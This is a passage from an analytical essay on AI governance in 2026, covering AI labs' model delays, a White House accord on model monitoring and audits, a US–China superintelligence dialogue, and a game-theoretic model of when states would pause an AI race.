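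Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay happened. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. But the company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog accepts that something was postponed.

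Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only eleven days, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Part of the rise may have come from some funds having to buy the shares because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its indexes that day. But when company leaders called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, many investors sold AI shares. This suggests they would resist a longer pause across the industry, though other news may also have affected prices.

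These delays are evidence against the most extreme version of the argument, that competition makes any voluntary restraint ruinous. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without a binding agreement and remained among the leading developers. But OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost" and of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Voluntary restraint will probably get harder as the delays get longer.

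### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed a one-page White House accord. It asks each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

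Officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments don't limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop it. An auditor might still make the danger harder for a board to ignore, which would matter if directors currently know less about it than their engineers do.

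The administration is also suspicious of companies that want to slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating several AI companies and has warned against using safety concerns to win regulations that keep competitors out. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, told the companies that if they really wanted to slow down, they should do it without asking permission. But a company that slows down alone can fall behind the others, so the companies want common rules.

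The dialogue with China has produced slightly more. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would begin by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

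In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

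Keeping people involved in military decisions requires little sacrifice from either government, and both can still build more powerful AI. The warning channel may prove more useful, because incident reports would give each government some evidence of how seriously the other takes the danger. Each needs to know this before it can trust the other to hold back. An agreement not to build superintelligence would need far more, including inspections that neither government has proposed.

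### Whether belief in the prize and the danger rise together

The same evidence often supports the belief that superintelligence is valuable and the belief that it is dangerous. A model that can break into another company's computers is more useful to an army and more alarming to its developers. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei described himself as one of the people most bullish about rapid progress in AI, and said he had wanted to speak more forcefully as the systems became more powerful. For people like Amodei, enthusiasm for superintelligence and fear of it both come from taking its capabilities seriously, so growing fear is unlikely to replace the enthusiasm.

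Commercial interest affects the two beliefs differently at different companies. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, said in September that a slowdown would not happen. A slowdown would have reduced Nvidia's chip sales. But AI developers might gain from exaggerating the danger if strict rules kept smaller competitors out. Altman has acknowledged that some people may be using real risks, knowingly or not, as a reason to concentrate control of AI in a few companies.

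This suspicion cannot explain everyone's warnings. Jacob Coxon, who has also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He has pledged to donate his equity, so he has little to gain from rules that favour his former employers.

Commercial interest probably does most harm by encouraging leaders to believe that they can be trusted with the technology. *Data-centre slowdown*, a column in Mint, suggests that the heads of the leading companies do not trust one another with very powerful AI, and that each feels only he can handle it well. For someone who thinks this way, greater danger can be a reason to build superintelligence before someone more careless does. A leader will forgo it only if he considers his own project too dangerous, and reaching that conclusion would hurt both his finances and his pride.

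### Whether rising concern makes a moratorium more likely

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which makes a moratorium more likely to be in their interest, and that this fear now drives state policy. They cite the 2023 open letters, the polls, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Days after the order, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and several governments later set up AI safety institutes. But Roussel and colleagues do not mention that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in 2026 he was still rejecting anything that might "stifle" the technology.

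Their model does support a link between fear and restraint. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states, at the 15 per cent risk they assume and at 30 per cent. As before, C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

| Perceived risk of a race | Mutual pause is stable when C is above | Pausing alone makes sense when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
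| 30%, at the same speed | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 30%, because states cut more corners to go faster | 0.6 | 21 |

If the race seems more dangerous but no faster, it becomes easier to justify a pause, whether by one state alone or by both together. But if the race is more dangerous because states are cutting more corners, pausing alone becomes much harder to justify, since a state that did so would have only about a 5 per cent chance of winning. The two states could still keep to a mutual pause, but they would need more trust to begin one.

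Governments may fear superintelligence more but be no more willing to pause, if they also come to value it more. Suppose C is 4 for both governments. At a 15 per cent risk, each should pause only if it expects the other to. If the risk doubles to 30 per cent and the speed does not change, each should pause whatever the other does. But suppose the AI that caused the alarm also makes a safe win look four times as valuable. C then falls to 1, and each should again pause only if it expects the other to. If C had fallen to 1 while the risk stayed at 15 per cent, both would race.

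These calculations assume that both governments see the same danger. Carlsmith warns that leaders who do not believe in the danger may race whatever anyone else does. The alarm of 2026 spread mainly among people who work on AI and changed what their companies did. It has affected the American government less, though that government would have to agree to any moratorium with China.

That does not refute the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which concern can grow for years without changing a government's best choice, until it crosses a threshold and the best choice changes suddenly. A serious accident might persuade a president who had ignored surveys. But the moratorium they describe is temporary, and fear alone need not lead anyone to want a permanent one. Amodei and Altman both expect safety work to make more powerful AI acceptable in time. As long as they believe that, greater fear gives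 them a reason to wait longer, but not to give up superintelligence.
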